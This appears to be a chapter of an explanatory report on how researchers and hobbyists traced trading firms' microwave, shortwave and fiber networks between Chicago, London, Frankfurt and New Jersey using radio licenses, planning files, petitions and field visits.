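### How many towers each firm used

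Themis Trading's *Hi Manoj!* (2014) published tower counts from Laumonier's map of the region around Britain and France:

| Firm | Towers | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Jump Trading | 45 | Trading |
| Vigilant | 22 | Network company of the trading firm DRW |
| Optiver | 18 | Trading |
| Latent | 13 | Selling network access |
| McKay | 13 | Selling network access |
| Flow Traders | 7 | Trading |

Themis Trading calls these firms the towers' owners, which is wrong in at least some cases, since Jump was only a tenant at Wavre. The counts add up to 118, but there were fewer towers because firms shared some of them. The Flobecq tower alone should appear in three firms' counts.

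Jump had the most towers, but Laumonier wrote that some competitors were faster. McKay wanted to connect only London and Frankfurt, but Jump, Vigilant, Optiver and Flow Traders also ran links west to Cornwall, where an Atlantic cable comes ashore.

Several of the attributions were well established, such as World Class Wireless to Jump. Laumonier's photographs proved that the dishes in them existed, but didn't show on their own who owned them. He was least sure whether the firms used the paths in the files, and said he would love to know if Jump, Optiver and Vigilant really used the ones between Newhaven and the Isle of Wight.

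A reader warned under the post that the firms might not have built every link on the map, and that some hops were "clearly impossible". Another replied that better equipment had made some of those hops possible. The counts are therefore best treated as the number of towers where a firm had a dish or at least planned one.

Laumonier's contacts told him things that no register would have contained. He learned that Jump shared its network with a company called Perseus, which had customers of its own, and with a second data provider he agreed not to name. He then worked out what sharing does to speed:

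1. A 64-byte message takes a little over 6 microseconds to send at 100 megabits per second.
2. Suppose four customers each send one within about 3 microseconds. The link can send only one at a time, so the others have to queue.
3. The fourth message is through 21 microseconds after its owner sends it, instead of 6.

Laumonier concluded that no customer could be as fast as Jump, the network's owner, but that follows only if Jump's messages go first in the queue. In the example, the fastest customer is the one who sends first. But the queue can add 15 microseconds, as much as a 4.5 km detour, and that delay wouldn't appear on any map of towers.

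McKay's co-founder, Tyč, could check part of the map because he knew where McKay's own European towers were. In his June 2016 slides, *Exchanges vs networks*, Tyč (2016) discussed rivals' plans for "new Eiffel Towers" and then told the audience to read the blog Sniper in Mahwah. He added that this was not an endorsement, but that the blog was "still the best source of information".

### The Richborough masts

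The "Eiffel Towers" were two proposed masts in Kent. MacKenzie explains that the geodesic between London and Frankfurt crosses the Kent coast near Richborough, where the sea crossing is too long for standard towers. The firms had to cross farther south, which added around ten microseconds, the equivalent of 3 km. A mast about 300 m tall would have let them take the more direct path.

The first clue was a set of new radio licenses for the Richborough area. According to Themis Trading's *The Case of the Small English Town vs The Large HFT Tower* (2016), British regulators granted them to Vigilant in 2015, when the area had no tower for the dishes. The licenses showed where Vigilant wanted to build its Channel crossing.

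Vigilant then had to win over the neighbors. At a public meeting in the village of Ash, a resident who had done some research asked whether the mast was for high-frequency trading. Vigilant's representative answered that such trading made up perhaps 3 or 4% of the company's activities, and later said he would need to check. AmsterdamTrader's *Lenterman joins Citadel* reprints part of Laumonier's transcript.

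When asked if the mast belonged to a trading network between London and Frankfurt, the representative agreed that it was a network between the UK and Belgium. He denied that Vigilant already had a connection through the Swingate towers, although Laumonier had listed it there in 2014. He would not comment on Houtem. He had said he was not an engineer, so he may not have known the answers.

Ash Parish Council voted unanimously against the mast in February 2016. Themis Trading wrote as if this settled the matter, but a parish council can only give its opinion. Dover District Council had to decide, and by then it had a second application, from New Line Networks:

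| | Vigilant Global | New Line Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firms behind it | DRW | Jump and Virtu |
| Height | 322 m | 305 m |
| Site | Richborough Power Station | Kings End Farm |
| Offer to the community | Fund of at least £2 million | Company sharing some revenue with local groups |
| Committee vote, January 2017 | Refused, with one abstention | Refused unanimously |

The heights, sites and votes come from the local news site KentOnline. Out-Law's *Dover council rejects plans for high-speed trading masts* pairs each height with the wrong site. *Giant phone masts rejected* (2017), from CPRE Kent, a countryside charity that had objected to both masts, agrees with KentOnline. Vigilant also gives the same height for its own mast.

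The planning process revealed much more than a radio license would have. New Line stated in its application that the mast would shorten transmission times for traders' orders and give them a competitive advantage, according to Estates Gazette's *New Line Networks applies to build mast in Kent*. The firms had chosen the location for its line of sight to a mast in Belgium, so the public also learned roughly where the next tower was.

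National planning policy requires councils to keep the number of masts to a minimum, so each firm had to explain in its application why its mast was necessary. Each also said its mast had room for the other's equipment. The planning officer argued, in a report quoted by KentOnline, that if either mast could serve both firms, there was no case for building two. CPRE Kent saw no sign that the firms had discussed sharing.

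The officer's other objections were about the landscape and historic buildings, including a Roman fort and a medieval church. One councillor called Vigilant's proposal the worst planning application he had seen in 26 years.

The council formally refused Vigilant's mast in February 2017. A planning lawyer quoted by Out-Law said that about a third of such appeals succeed, but Vigilant (2017) announced in August that it would not appeal. In March 2019, MacKenzie reported that all three remaining competitors were still crossing farther south. The council approved a microwave tower at a farm on Richborough Road in January 2024, but through a simplified procedure that allows only masts far shorter than 300 m.

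### Filling in a country with no records

Laumonier's sources varied widely by country. In Britain he could use radio licenses and planning files. In Belgium he had scattered dossiers, which he supplemented with photographs. In France he identified the building in Dunkirk, but he did not know whether Jump had used a tower in Calais before it bought Houtem. In 2018, while investigating traders' shortwave stations, he could search British public records but had only "hints about Germany", according to SWLing Post's *Mystery traders using shortwave to cross oceans with less latency* (2018). Regulators may have opened or closed their records since then.

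If an analyst can get nothing from Germany, the chain is known only as far as Liège, but it has to end at FR2 in Frankfurt, about 230 km away. The analyst can narrow down what lies between in several ways.

A hop across a border has one end in each country, so one country's records can help locate a tower in the other. If the Belgian file gives the receiver's position, as an American license does, it gives the location of the first tower in Germany. If it gives only the direction of the beam, the tower must be somewhere along that line, and the height of the Belgian antenna limits how far away the tower can be.

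A hop can span up to 70 km, so the 230 km route needs at least four hops, with at least three towers between its ends.

**The need for speed.** A firm that is racing its rivals can't wander far from the direct line. For a tower halfway along a stretch of length S, at a distance y to one side, the extra distance is approximately:

extra distance ≈ 2y²/S

If the firm will accept 10 microseconds of delay on this stretch, or 3 km of extra path, each tower can be at most about 19 km from the straight line between the two ends. All the towers must then lie inside a narrow ellipse with an area of about 6,800 km². That is far too large to search on foot, but an analyst could start with the tallest structures in it and look for dishes that point along the route.

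**Published latencies.** Tyč's slides plot McKay's average weekly latency from Basildon to Frankfurt from November 2015 to April 2016, and label one change a "route improvement". An outsider could use the chart to date a route change, even if the new tower was in a country that published no records. To locate the change, they would have to check the other countries' records for that week. If those showed no change, the new tower would probably be in Germany.

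These methods can't identify a firm, and they work much less well for a network that doesn't need to be fast. If its owner accepted an extra 100 microseconds between Liège and Frankfurt, the towers could be up to 61 km from the direct line, and the search area would more than triple.

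## Shortwave stations hidden under experimental licenses

Microwave links can't cross the Atlantic, so a firm sending prices from Chicago to London or Frankfurt had to use an undersea cable for most of the trip. Shortwave radio offered a faster way across. By 2018, trading firms had built at least three shortwave stations within 100 miles of the CME's data center. They held experimental licenses under unfamiliar company names, and the searches for microwave networks did not cover that type of license.

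### One station at each end

Shortwave signals have frequencies of roughly 2 to 25 MHz, hundreds of times lower than the traders' microwave links use. The ionosphere, a region of electrically charged gas high in the atmosphere, bends them back toward the ground. They come down far beyond the horizon and can bounce up again, so a firm can send signals across an ocean with only one transmitter and one receiver.

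The bounces add little delay. London's data centers are about 6,400 km from Aurora. If a signal bounces twice off a layer 300 km up, it travels about 240 km farther than that:

- shortwave: 6,640 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 22.1 ms
- perfectly straight fiber: 6,400 km ÷ 299,792 km/s × 3/2 ≈ 32.0 ms

In slides from June 2018, Van Valzah gives rounder figures of 20 and 30 ms. This 10 ms lead is nearly four times the lead microwave had over Spread Networks' cable.

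The drawback is low capacity, which Van Valzah put at a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, a 64-byte message takes over 100 ms to send, so fiber would deliver it much sooner. A 10-bit message takes only 2 ms. Firms therefore had to send very short messages, and at least one built software for this purpose. Kevin Nielsen of the trading firm Optiver described an algorithm that detects changes in one market, encodes them and decides which to send first. His statement is attached to a petition by the Shortwave Modernization Coalition (2023), a group of trading firms that wants permanent shortwave licenses.

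Some stations are faster than Van Valzah's estimate. *Greater Chicago HF Trading Stations* (Wilson, 2023), a survey of the sites with photographs and recordings, lists rates of 12.5 to 50 kilobits per second for one station in Indiana. Even at 50 kilobits per second, a 64-byte message takes 10 ms to send, which uses up the whole lead.

Shortwave is also unreliable. The height of the ionosphere changes with the time of day and the roughly 11-year sunspot cycle, so an operator needs several frequencies and has to switch to whichever one works.

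### A different license in a different database

FCC rules allow businesses to use shortwave only for a few narrow purposes, and sending market data abroad isn't one of them. The coalition counted 21,507 active shortwave licenses in the Universal Licensing System, and only 61 of them were ordinary business licenses.

The firms applied instead for experimental licenses, which give temporary permission to test radio technology. The FCC files these licenses in a separate database, the Experimental Licensing System. The program that Bhattacherjee and colleagues wrote in 2020 read a different database, so it could not have found any shortwave stations, whatever filters they chose.

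### A detour through West Chicago

In March 2018, Van Valzah was between jobs as a performance engineer for trading firms. Mud on the usual bike path forced a detour through an industrial park in West Chicago, where Van Valzah saw a tower with four antennas large enough to be visible from half a mile away. Van Valzah, an amateur radio operator, recognized them as similar to the ones amateurs use to talk across oceans. But a microwave dish hung between the top two, which made no sense for an amateur. The tower also lacked the triangular frames that hold antennas on a cell tower.

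U.S. Cellular built the structure as a cell tower in 2009, had stopped using it by 2012 and sold it at the end of 2014. Van Valzah found a box in the garbage at its base for a software-defined radio, which engineers can reprogram to send different kinds of signals. The dish pointed toward the CME's data center, and the large antennas pointed northeast, toward Europe.

### Nine hits, three stations

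Van Valzah then searched the FCC's records for experimental shortwave sites within 100 miles of the CME, using techniques learned from Laumonier's blog. The search returned nine:

| Result | Hits |
|---|---|
| Spurious | 2 |
| No shortwave antennas at the site | 4 |
| West Chicago, already known | 1 |
| New stations, at Wanatah, Indiana, and Elburn, Illinois | 2 |

Three of the nine hits were real stations, a precision of 33%. Excluding West Chicago, which Van Valzah had already found, two of eight were real, or 25%. These percentages are very rough, because a true rate from about 7% to 70% could plausibly produce three real stations in nine hits.

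A low hit rate did little harm here because one person could check nine sites with aerial images and a car. At the same rate, 900 candidate sites would mean 600 wasted trips.

Some licensees may not have built their stations yet. In Alpine, New Jersey, the FCC approved construction of a shortwave station on August 1, 2017, but Van Valzah found no shortwave antenna there on June 9, 2018. A single visit isn't conclusive, because stations change. In West Chicago, somebody removed two of the four antennas between March 10 and April 22, 2018. Someone who visited before a station was finished or after its owner took it down would wrongly count the license as a false alarm.

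The number of stations the search missed is harder to estimate. The search returned the West Chicago site, which Van Valzah had found without it, but that is only one test case. By July, Van Valzah had found a fourth station linking the CME with Europe, according to the SWLing Post's *Shortwave Trading Part III* (2018). Either the June search missed it, or its antennas went up afterward.

A radius of 100 miles may also be too small. The Wanatah station is about 120 km (75 miles) from the CME, but going through it adds only about 60 km, or 0.2 ms, to the trip to London. That delay would matter in a race against another shortwave station, but it is small compared with a 10 ms lead over fiber. A microwave firm couldn't have accepted a similar delay, which would have dropped the leader of the 2020 ranking to seventh place out of nine.

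### Which way the antennas pointed

Van Valzah proposed that a site should be called a shortwave trading station only if it has at least a shortwave antenna pointing toward a distant market and some path to a local one, such as a microwave dish aimed at the exchange. The SWLing Post's *Shortwave Trading Part IV (Final Post)* (2018) reprints these requirements.

The bearings of the antennas around Chicago closely matched the routes to London and Frankfurt. The geodesic from Aurora to London starts at a bearing of about 48°, and the one to Frankfurt at about 46°. The FCC's record for the Elburn station gave a bearing of 48°, and the antennas at Wanatah pointed at about 45°.

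Those bearings are too close together to tell the two cities apart. Van Valzah noted that the beam from Elburn covered both. The slides nevertheless assign two of the West Chicago antennas to London and two to Frankfurt, which can only be a guess.

Anyone who wants to reach Europe from Illinois will point an antenna northeast, so the microwave dishes are the better evidence. The evidence was different at each station:

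- **West Chicago:** The dish pointed toward the CME.
- **Elburn:** Van Valzah couldn't find the microwave link in the FCC's database. GPS readings at the tower and at a point under the beam showed that the beam led toward the CME, 16 miles away and probably a single hop.
- **Wanatah:** The tower's owner had microwave links running into Illinois, but they ended at Oak Forest, two thirds of the way to the CME. Van Valzah concluded that a local internet provider, UrbanCom.Net, carried the signal from there to Aurora.

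The case for Wanatah was therefore the weakest in 2018, because Van Valzah had inferred the last third of the path.

### What the applications left out

Applicants for experimental licenses can ask the FCC to withhold confidential business information, and the trading firms' licensees did so routinely. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes what several of them removed from the public versions:

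| Licensee | Withheld |
|---|---|
| RCA Telecom | Antenna patterns, diagrams and orientation, and test plans |
| Rockland Wireless | Technical narrative, antenna patterns, tower layout |
| Alpha Bravo Communications | Narrative and antenna specifications |
| County Information Services | Narrative |
| Toggle Communications | Test methods, hypotheses and expected results |
| Skycast Services | A description of its test program |

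Skycast left the title of its exhibit in the public file, and the title gives away the route: "Confidential Description of Continuing Experimental North America-to-Europe Wideband HF Program". (HF, for high frequency, is another name for shortwave.)

These applicants could hide much more than microwave licensees, whose ordinary licenses include the antenna model and the direction of the beam. But Wilson's survey, made after most of these applications, still gives coordinates, frequencies and a licensee's name for every station. With the coordinates, anyone can drive to the site and see the antennas, including the orientation that RCA could keep out of the file.

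In 2023, Skywave Networks, a company in the same industry, filed freedom-of-information requests for the redacted pages from seven licensees, arguing that it needed them to assess the coalition's petition. FCC staff refused to release any of the pages. In December 2025, the commissioners upheld the refusals because disclosure would help competitors and the petition already included a 35-page engineering study.

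### The petition as an answer key

The Shortwave Modernization Coalition filed its petition on April 28, 2023. It wanted to use its members' years of testing as evidence that permanent stations would not disturb anyone, so it had to identify the test stations, and the petition's second footnote lists the shell companies.

The coalition's seven members were six trading firms and a joint venture between two of them, Jump and Virtu. The table matches the licensees in the footnote with the stations Wilson found around Chicago a few months later.

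| Trading firm | Licensee | Stations in Wilson's survey |
|---|---|---|
| DRW | Skycast Services | – |
| IMC | Toggle Communications | West Chicago, Elburn |
| IMC | RCA Telecom | – |
| Jump and Virtu | 10Band | Two near Elburn |
| Optiver | County Information Services | Wanatah |
| Tower Research | m-Wave Networks | Aurora |
| Tower Research | Rockland Wireless | – |
| Tower Research | Alpha Bravo Communications | Near Elburn, under construction |

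In 2018, outsiders made only a few attributions that can be checked against the footnote, partly because Van Valzah withheld the owners' names. Most appear in *Experiments Look to Leverage Low-Latency HF to Shave Microseconds off Trade Times* (2018), an article by ARRL, the national association of radio amateurs.

**New Line Networks near Maple Park.** Bloomberg had reported that New Line, the venture of Jump and Virtu, was behind the station that Van Valzah placed in nearby Elburn. ARRL repeated this but found no experimental license in New Line's name. In the petition, John Madigan, a director of the venture's parent company, declared under penalty of perjury that New Line owned 10Band, which had held an experimental license for six years. The license was in 10Band's name, so a search for "New Line" would not have found it.

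The petition confirms that the venture had a shortwave license, but not that it owned this field. Wilson places one 10Band station on Beith Road near Elburn and shows wire antennas there, which fits ARRL's description of a wire array between two towers. But a company called DPA Mac had a station only about 1.4 km away. Both stations are about 16 miles from the CME. Bloomberg was probably right about the site too, since it had searched public records for the owner.

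ARRL named Toggle Communications as the user of the West Chicago site, and Wilson found Toggle there in 2023. The petition gives the name ARRL didn't have, IMC.

ARRL reported that Virtu had taken over another experimental license, WH2XVO, from Services Development Company. The petition doesn't mention this license, but that isn't evidence against ARRL's report. The license could have lapsed by 2023, and the petition's list of call signs is incomplete, since it omits two that appear in the attached declarations.

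Laumonier wrote in a 2018 introduction to Van Valzah's first article that at least five trading firms had been found behind the shell companies. He did not name them, but the petition names six firms.

None of the 2018 attributions turned out to be wrong, but there were too few to establish how reliable such attributions are. The petition also strengthens the Wanatah attribution. In the declaration, Nielsen links County Information Services to Optiver and says it had operated under experimental authority for seven years, since about 2016. Van Valzah had dated the Wanatah towers to mid-2016.

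### Half the stations are not in the key

The petition covers only firms that joined the coalition. Wilson visited 14 sites belonging to ten licensees, and the footnote accounts for seven of the sites and five of the licensees. The other five licensees were DPA Mac, Delmarva Broadband Services, FalconION, Farside Communications and Parable Broadcasting. They may have different owners, and some may be unrelated to trading, although Wilson included them all in a survey of trading stations.

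Wilson lists the same five frequency ranges for FalconION as for Tower Research's m-Wave. Like a shared law firm, the match is weak evidence of a common owner.

Shortwave spreads so widely that anyone with a suitable receiver can hear whether a station is on the air, which isn't possible with a narrow microwave beam. Wilson recorded signals at several sites, including bursts of data from Toggle's Elburn station, but found other stations silent. Van Valzah expected the firms to encrypt their messages, which would hide the prices but not the fact that a station was transmitting.

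Matching a signal to a licensee was harder. Toggle and 10Band had towers about 740 m apart near Elburn, and Wilson warned that it was sometimes difficult to tell which station a signal came from. A transmitted call sign would identify the station, but the FCC had excused several stations from sending one. RCA Telecom, for example, said one of its stations was "not capable of transmitting station identification", and the FCC waived the rule, according to ExperimentalRadio.News' *High-power shortwave trading*.

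### Objections from amateurs and the Coast Guard

The coalition petitioned for permanent licenses with up to 20 kilowatts of transmitter power. The petition attracted about 900 comments, many from radio amateurs who opposed it, according to Radio World's *Financial Traders Seek Permanency for Shortwave Data*. ARRL pointed out that existing business users of these bands could use only 1 kilowatt. It also argued that the coalition's engineering study ignored signals that travel along the ground and overestimated background noise in rural areas.

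Federal agencies were also worried. NTIA, which manages the federal government's use of radio, filed *Comments of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* in August 2023. It counted more than 120,000 frequency assignments held by 28 agencies in the band and complained that the petition dealt with their protection in a one-sentence footnote. It asked the FCC either to demand much more information or to exclude government and safety frequencies. The Coast Guard opposed the petition outright, because ships use shortwave for distress calls and a group of powerful stations sending constant price updates could drown them out.

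The coalition replied that its members' equipment checks that a channel is free before transmitting and switches channels if another user appears. It also said that no member had received a verified complaint of interference in years of testing. But interference could have gone unreported. ARRL noted that the stations transmit at unknown times and change frequency, so a listener who suffers interference may not know whom to complain about.

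The FCC closed part of that gap in mid-December 2025, when it revoked the exemptions from station identification. The change will help outsiders more if the stations identify themselves in a format that ordinary receivers can decode, which ARRL called for in 2023.

Also in 2025, three firms with ties to trading obtained station grants under the international broadcasting rules, so an investigator would have to search a third set of records. The FCC restricted these stations to broadcasting. Radio World suggests that this left the petition as the firms' only way to get permanent spectrum for data. The coalition's consultants met FCC officials on December 5, 2025, and argued that the agency was in effect denying the petition by not deciding on it. The petition was still pending in early 2026, almost three years after the coalition filed it.

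### The Skywave lawsuit

Skywave also sued Virtu and others in October 2024, alleging that they had fraudulently obtained and used experimental licenses, in violation of federal racketeering law. GuruFocus' *High-Frequency Traders Accused of Misusing FCC Licenses for Market Advantage* (2024) reported Skywave's claim that the firms, including Jump, had built illegal commercial networks that gave them a 9 ms advantage. The figure is plausible, since shortwave is calculated to be about 10 ms faster than straight fiber, but that doesn't show how the firms used shortwave.

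The defendants called the complaint meritless and said Skywave had sued too late. Their main argument was that only the FCC could decide whether the licenses were proper, and that Skywave had already made the same allegations to the agency in 2023. Judge Georgia Alexakis of the federal district court in northern Illinois agreed that the court had no jurisdiction and dismissed the case. This account comes from *Virtu Financial Wins Dismissal of RICO Suit* (2025), a notice by Virtu's lawyers at Paul, Weiss, who acknowledge that the court did not reach their other arguments. The judge therefore did not decide whether the allegations were true.

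The same notice confirms the stations' purpose, describing the licenses as permission to transmit financial market data by shortwave. The dispute is over whether the firms only tested the links or also traded on the data they received. The FCC has distinguished between the two. It let 10Band send market data to as many as 50 outside participants in a trial, but stated that the operation was "not permitted for stock trading".

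A radio receiver can't show whether firms are trading on shortwave signals or only testing them, because a test message sounds the same as one that triggers a trade in London. Tick data might show this. If firms were trading on news sent by shortwave, some London prices should react to Chicago about 10 ms early, but only when the ionosphere was carrying the signal. This would be the shortwave equivalent of Shkilko and Sokolov's rain test, and it wouldn't identify the firm either.

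## The fiber line that needed no spectrum license

The owners of the microwave and shortwave networks had to give a regulator their networks' coordinates because they used radio. Spread Networks used fiber, so it didn't have to. Its cable opened in 2010 and was the fastest link between Chicago and New Jersey until the microwave routes overtook it. The cable crossed the same states as those routes and served the same kind of customer, but an outsider who wanted to find it before it opened would have had to search the papers of utility boards, highway departments and townships.

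### 825 miles of new trench

Dan Spivey, who had traded options in Chicago, founded Spread Networks, and investors led by Jim Barksdale, a former head of Netscape, funded it. Spread "began quietly buying up rights-of-way", or permission to run a cable across land, according to a *Wired* article that Pekelo (2012) reposted on a traders' forum as *How Wall Street Got Addicted to Light-Speed Trading*. The new route was about 140 miles (225 km) shorter than the best existing cable. Most long cables follow railways, but Spread dug its own trench and got permits to blast through rock, according to WatersTechnology's *Spread Networks Lights Chicago-NY Link*.

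In the launch announcement, Spread Networks (2010) gave the length as 825 miles and the round-trip time as 13.33 ms. The length explains almost all of the time:

- length: 825 miles ≈ 1,328 km
- light in glass, at two thirds of its speed in a vacuum: 1,328 km ÷ 299,792 km/s × 3/2 ≈ 6.64 ms one way
- announced time: 13.33 ms ÷ 2 ≈ 6.67 ms one way

Bends and slack made the fiber line some 200 km longer than the geodesic from the Chicago data center to Carteret, which is about 1,128 km. None of the fifteen microwave routes of 2012 had that much extra distance, although a passage from *Flash Boys* in The Beachwood Reporter's *Chicago's Flash Boys* calls the fiber line "maybe the most insistently straight path ever dug into the earth".

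By press estimates, the cable cost about $300 million, or roughly $226,000 per kilometer, so each kilometer cost almost as much as an entire microwave hop. The cable soon lost its speed advantage to microwave, and in 2017 the fiber company Zayo agreed to buy Spread for $127 million.

### What people heard along the route

Spread wanted to keep the project secret until it opened, but it couldn't hide the digging. In Clearfield, Pennsylvania, a contractor told the supervisors of Lawrence Township that work on a fiber line would start in January 2010. GantNews, a local news site, reported that the project belonged to a company called Northeastern ITS, would create 420 jobs in the state and would provide a "telecommunications backbone" for towns in northern Pennsylvania. The article doesn't mention Spread, Chicago or trading.

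Farther east, the crews closed a lane of Route 45 near Boalsburg. For *Riding the Wall Street Trail*, the epilogue of *Flash Boys*, Lewis talked to cyclists who had watched them dig. A local official had told the cyclists' club that the government was building the line to bring fast internet to colleges.

The official was wrong about who was building the line, but the promise to serve local towns proved partly true. Spread Networks' 2012 press release *Northeastern ITS to Provide 10 Gigabit per Second Service to Franklin, Pa* announced that the company's subsidiary would connect the small western Pennsylvania town to Chicago over the same cable. That one connection could carry nearly three times as much data as all fifteen microwave routes combined. Someone inspecting the trench could not have told whether the cable was for traders or for a town's internet connection, because it would serve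 both.

### The permissions Spread needed

Spread needed rights-of-way, blasting permits and approval from Pennsylvania's transportation department. It also needed a state's permission to sell telecommunications services, and that requirement produced the most revealing document.

Northeastern ITS applied to New Jersey's utility regulator in March 2009. The New Jersey Board of Public Utilities approved the application in *In the Matter of the Petition of Northeastern ITS, LLC* (2009), dated April 27, almost 14 months before the launch. The order identifies Spread Networks as the parent company and Barksdale Communications as the main owner, with 75%. It also names a sister company, Job 8, and describes a planned "east-to-west fiber route" in New Jersey that businesses could use to connect valuable data centers. Northeastern ITS filed its finances under seal.

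Anyone who opened the file could learn who the owners were but not where the cable would run or end, which was the reverse of a microwave license.

| Date | Source | What an outsider could learn | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New Jersey's order | Parent company, owners, a planned route across the state | The path and both ends |
| Before January 2010 | News report from Clearfield | Subsidiary, contractor, one place on the route | Parent company, purpose, both ends |
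| 2010 | Trench beside Route 45 | Exact position along that road | Owner, purpose, both ends |
| June 22, 2010 | Spread's announcement | Purpose, length, latency, the two cities | The path between them |

Nobody is known to have put these pieces together before Spread announced the cable, although a rival could have done so and kept quiet. It would have been possible in principle, because the name Northeastern ITS connects the New Jersey order to the Clearfield report, and Clearfield is about 15 km from the geodesic between Chicago and Carteret, with Boalsburg about 30 km from it. But someone would first have had to suspect that the cable existed, and then guess which company names to look for in which towns. An analyst looking for microwave networks could instead search for every license within 10 km of the exchange.

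The public learned of the cable because Spread needed customers. The company planned its debut for a financial technology trade show in New York, and *Spread Networks to debut low latency New York to Chicago dark fiber* (Hardy, 2010) covered it for the trade press that day. "It's not easy to keep a fiber build quiet," Hardy wrote, but Spread had been developing the line for over three years. Today the route is easy to follow on the ground. Lewis describes white poles with orange domes that mark the buried cable every few hundred yards all the way to New Jersey. They are presumably there to keep people from digging it up, so they went in when the cable did.

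### One county's permit in 2026

Zayo, which bought Spread, is now building another long route, from Chicago to Columbus, Ohio. It is one of five that the company announced in January 2025 to meet demand from AI data centers. *Planned data corridor will pass through Mercer County* (Kincaid, 2026) describes what one rural county on the route got to see.

An engineering firm applied on Zayo's behalf for two permits to work beside public roads. The permits cover named stretches of Mercer Road and Celina Mendon Road, so for those few miles the county knows the route about as precisely as it would from a radio license. The commissioners worried that the crews would cut the pipes that drain the farmland, so they made Zayo post a $250,000 bond and pay $88.30 an hour for a county inspector. They had delayed the project for months but felt they couldn't refuse a company registered with the state's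 utility commission.

The inspector will see where the ducts go but not who will use them. Zayo told the county the fiber would run from Chicago to Columbus, and one commissioner called it a conduit for "what we presume is data transmission". Someone who wanted to map the whole route would have to collect similar permits from the other counties and the state highway departments. Some of those files may contain little detail, because a Mercer County commissioner said other counties had granted permission right away.

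### Why light in glass needs no frequency

The FCC's rules define radio waves as electromagnetic waves below 3,000 GHz that travel through space without an artificial guide. Light in a fiber meets neither condition, because its frequency is around 190,000 GHz and the glass guides it.

Nobody needs to coordinate wavelengths between fiber strands because each strand confines its own light. The core of a strand has a slightly higher refractive index than the glass around it, so light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back into the core and almost none escapes. Lewis describes Spread's cable as a plastic tube an inch and a half wide with about 400 strands inside. All 400 can carry the same wavelengths at the same time without interfering with each other.

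Unlike a microwave operator, a fiber owner can also change a link without telling a regulator. Spread's customers got their own pair of strands, chose the equipment for each end, and could replace it with something faster whenever they liked.

Even the maps of the radio networks relied on guesswork for the fiber between the last tower and the data center.

### The market got faster, but nobody could see where

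Spread's cable did show up in the trading data. Spread Networks (2010) announced on August 16 that customers were using the line. Laughlin and colleagues found that reaction times in New Jersey dropped by roughly 1 to 1.5 ms at about that time.

The drop is about what the new cable should have produced. The fastest earlier fiber took 7.25 to 7.95 ms, so a 6.65 ms cable should have saved 0.6 to 1.3 ms. Shortening the fiber by 225 km should have saved about 1.1 ms. Laughlin and colleagues note that the CME moved its matching computers from Chicago to Aurora around the same time, which would have added a fraction of a millisecond and hidden part of the improvement.

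Suppose that Spread had never announced anything, and an analyst had only the new travel time and a guess that the signal went by fiber. In 6.65 ms, light covers about 1,330 km of glass. The cable could then be anywhere inside an ellipse with Chicago and Carteret as its foci:

half-width = ½ × √(1,330² − 1,128²) ≈ 350 km

A cable of that length could go as far south as Charleston, West Virginia. The ellipse covers about 740,000 km², slightly larger than Texas. For the missing German towers between Liège and Frankfurt, the same reasoning gave only 6,800 km², because a radio network has to stay close to the geodesic to be competitive. The analyst couldn't even be sure there was a new cable, since faster equipment on an old one might have had a similar effect.

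### InterTubes, a map of the long-distance conduits

The closest fiber equivalent to the license reconstructions is a map of the main US long-distance cables, which Durairajan, Barford and colleagues built from public sources in *InterTubes* (2015). It shows conduits, the tubes or trenches that hold the cables of one or more companies. No comprehensive public map had existed before, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *113,000 Miles of Cable Power the U.S. Internet* (2016).

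They counted a cable as long-distance if it was at least 30 miles long, connected places with at least 100,000 people, or ran through a conduit that two or more providers shared. They then worked in four steps:

1. **Start with detailed maps.** Nine providers, including AT&T, Comcast and Zayo, had published maps with exact routes. These gave 267 cities or other endpoints, 1,258 links and 512 conduits.
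2. **Check them against public records.** The team looked for documents that confirmed a route or showed that several companies shared it.
3. **Add the vaguer maps.** Eleven more providers had published maps that showed which cities they connected but not how. The team provisionally placed these links along the nearest known road or railway.
4. **Correct the guesses.** They searched for records again, this time to find out which path each provider actually used.

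The finished map has 273 endpoints, 2,411 links and 542 conduits. Each link is one provider's connection, and the average conduit holds more than four of them.

The records included environmental impact statements, leases, franchise agreements with local governments, and settlements with landowners along railways. The team also used photographs from a city council project in Urbana, Illinois. For Sprint's line between Los Angeles and San Francisco, they entered the two cities, "fiber", the names of two providers and the abbreviation for a common type of lease into a search engine. The search returned an agency filing showing that Sprint shared the route with AT&T, CenturyLink, Level 3 and Verizon.

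Roads were a good guide to where the cables ran, and railways were a somewhat less reliable one. A few conduits followed neither, such as the one from Anaheim to Las Vegas, which runs beside a fuel pipeline.

### How complete is the map?

Durairajan and colleagues went through hundreds of documents but acknowledge that their map is incomplete. No official list of conduits exists to check it against, whereas the shortwave traders' petition let people check who was behind the stations. In a 2015 mailing-list discussion of the study, Rod Beck of Hibernia Networks wrote that the industry "classifies virtually everything as proprietary" (quoted in Donelan, 2015, *Re: Academic Paper*).

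The team compared their map with commercial ones, which looked much the same. But they suspected that the companies selling those maps had used the same evidence, so the agreement doesn't prove much. They also treated a link as confirmed if it followed a known right-of-way. That is reasonable for a cable whose owner has published its two ends, but a cable in an unexpected place would fail the test or never be considered.

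The team also checked the map against internet traffic, a more independent source. Traceroute is a program that lists the routers a message passes through, and the routers' names often indicate their city and owner. The team matched 4.9 million of these lists, from the first three months of 2014, to the conduits on the map. In the conduit between Portland and Seattle, the team had found 18 providers from documents. The traffic pointed to 13 more, so the documents had revealed at most 58% of the users of one of the busiest conduits in the country.

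Even the figure of 31 assumes that traffic between two cities went through the conduit the team knew about. Traceroute shows that a message went from Portland to Seattle, but not which trench it went through. If a second conduit runs between the two cities, the team would have credited its traffic to the known one. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) found that some pairs of cities have several fiber routes. It compared the conduit lengths in the InterTubes data with lengths obtained separately. The differences were small for many links but large for many others, and the additional routes explained part of the mismatch.

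For someone looking for a secret cable, the choice of providers matters more than the errors in length. All twenty companies on the map sell connections and had published their own maps. Spread isn't one of them, though its cable had been open for five years and had appeared in a bestselling book. The map may still include part of its path, if another provider used the same conduit. But a company that never published a map would be missing unless it appeared in someone else's paperwork.

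### What a conduit map leaves out

Someone with a perfect map of every conduit would still know very little about a particular data link.

Spread gave each customer a pair of strands, so a tube with 400 strands could hold 200 private networks, all of which appear on a map as one line. The owner also doesn't have to tell the officials who approve the digging who its customers are. "Zayo will not share who inhabits the fiber ducts," the Mercer County engineer told Kincaid.

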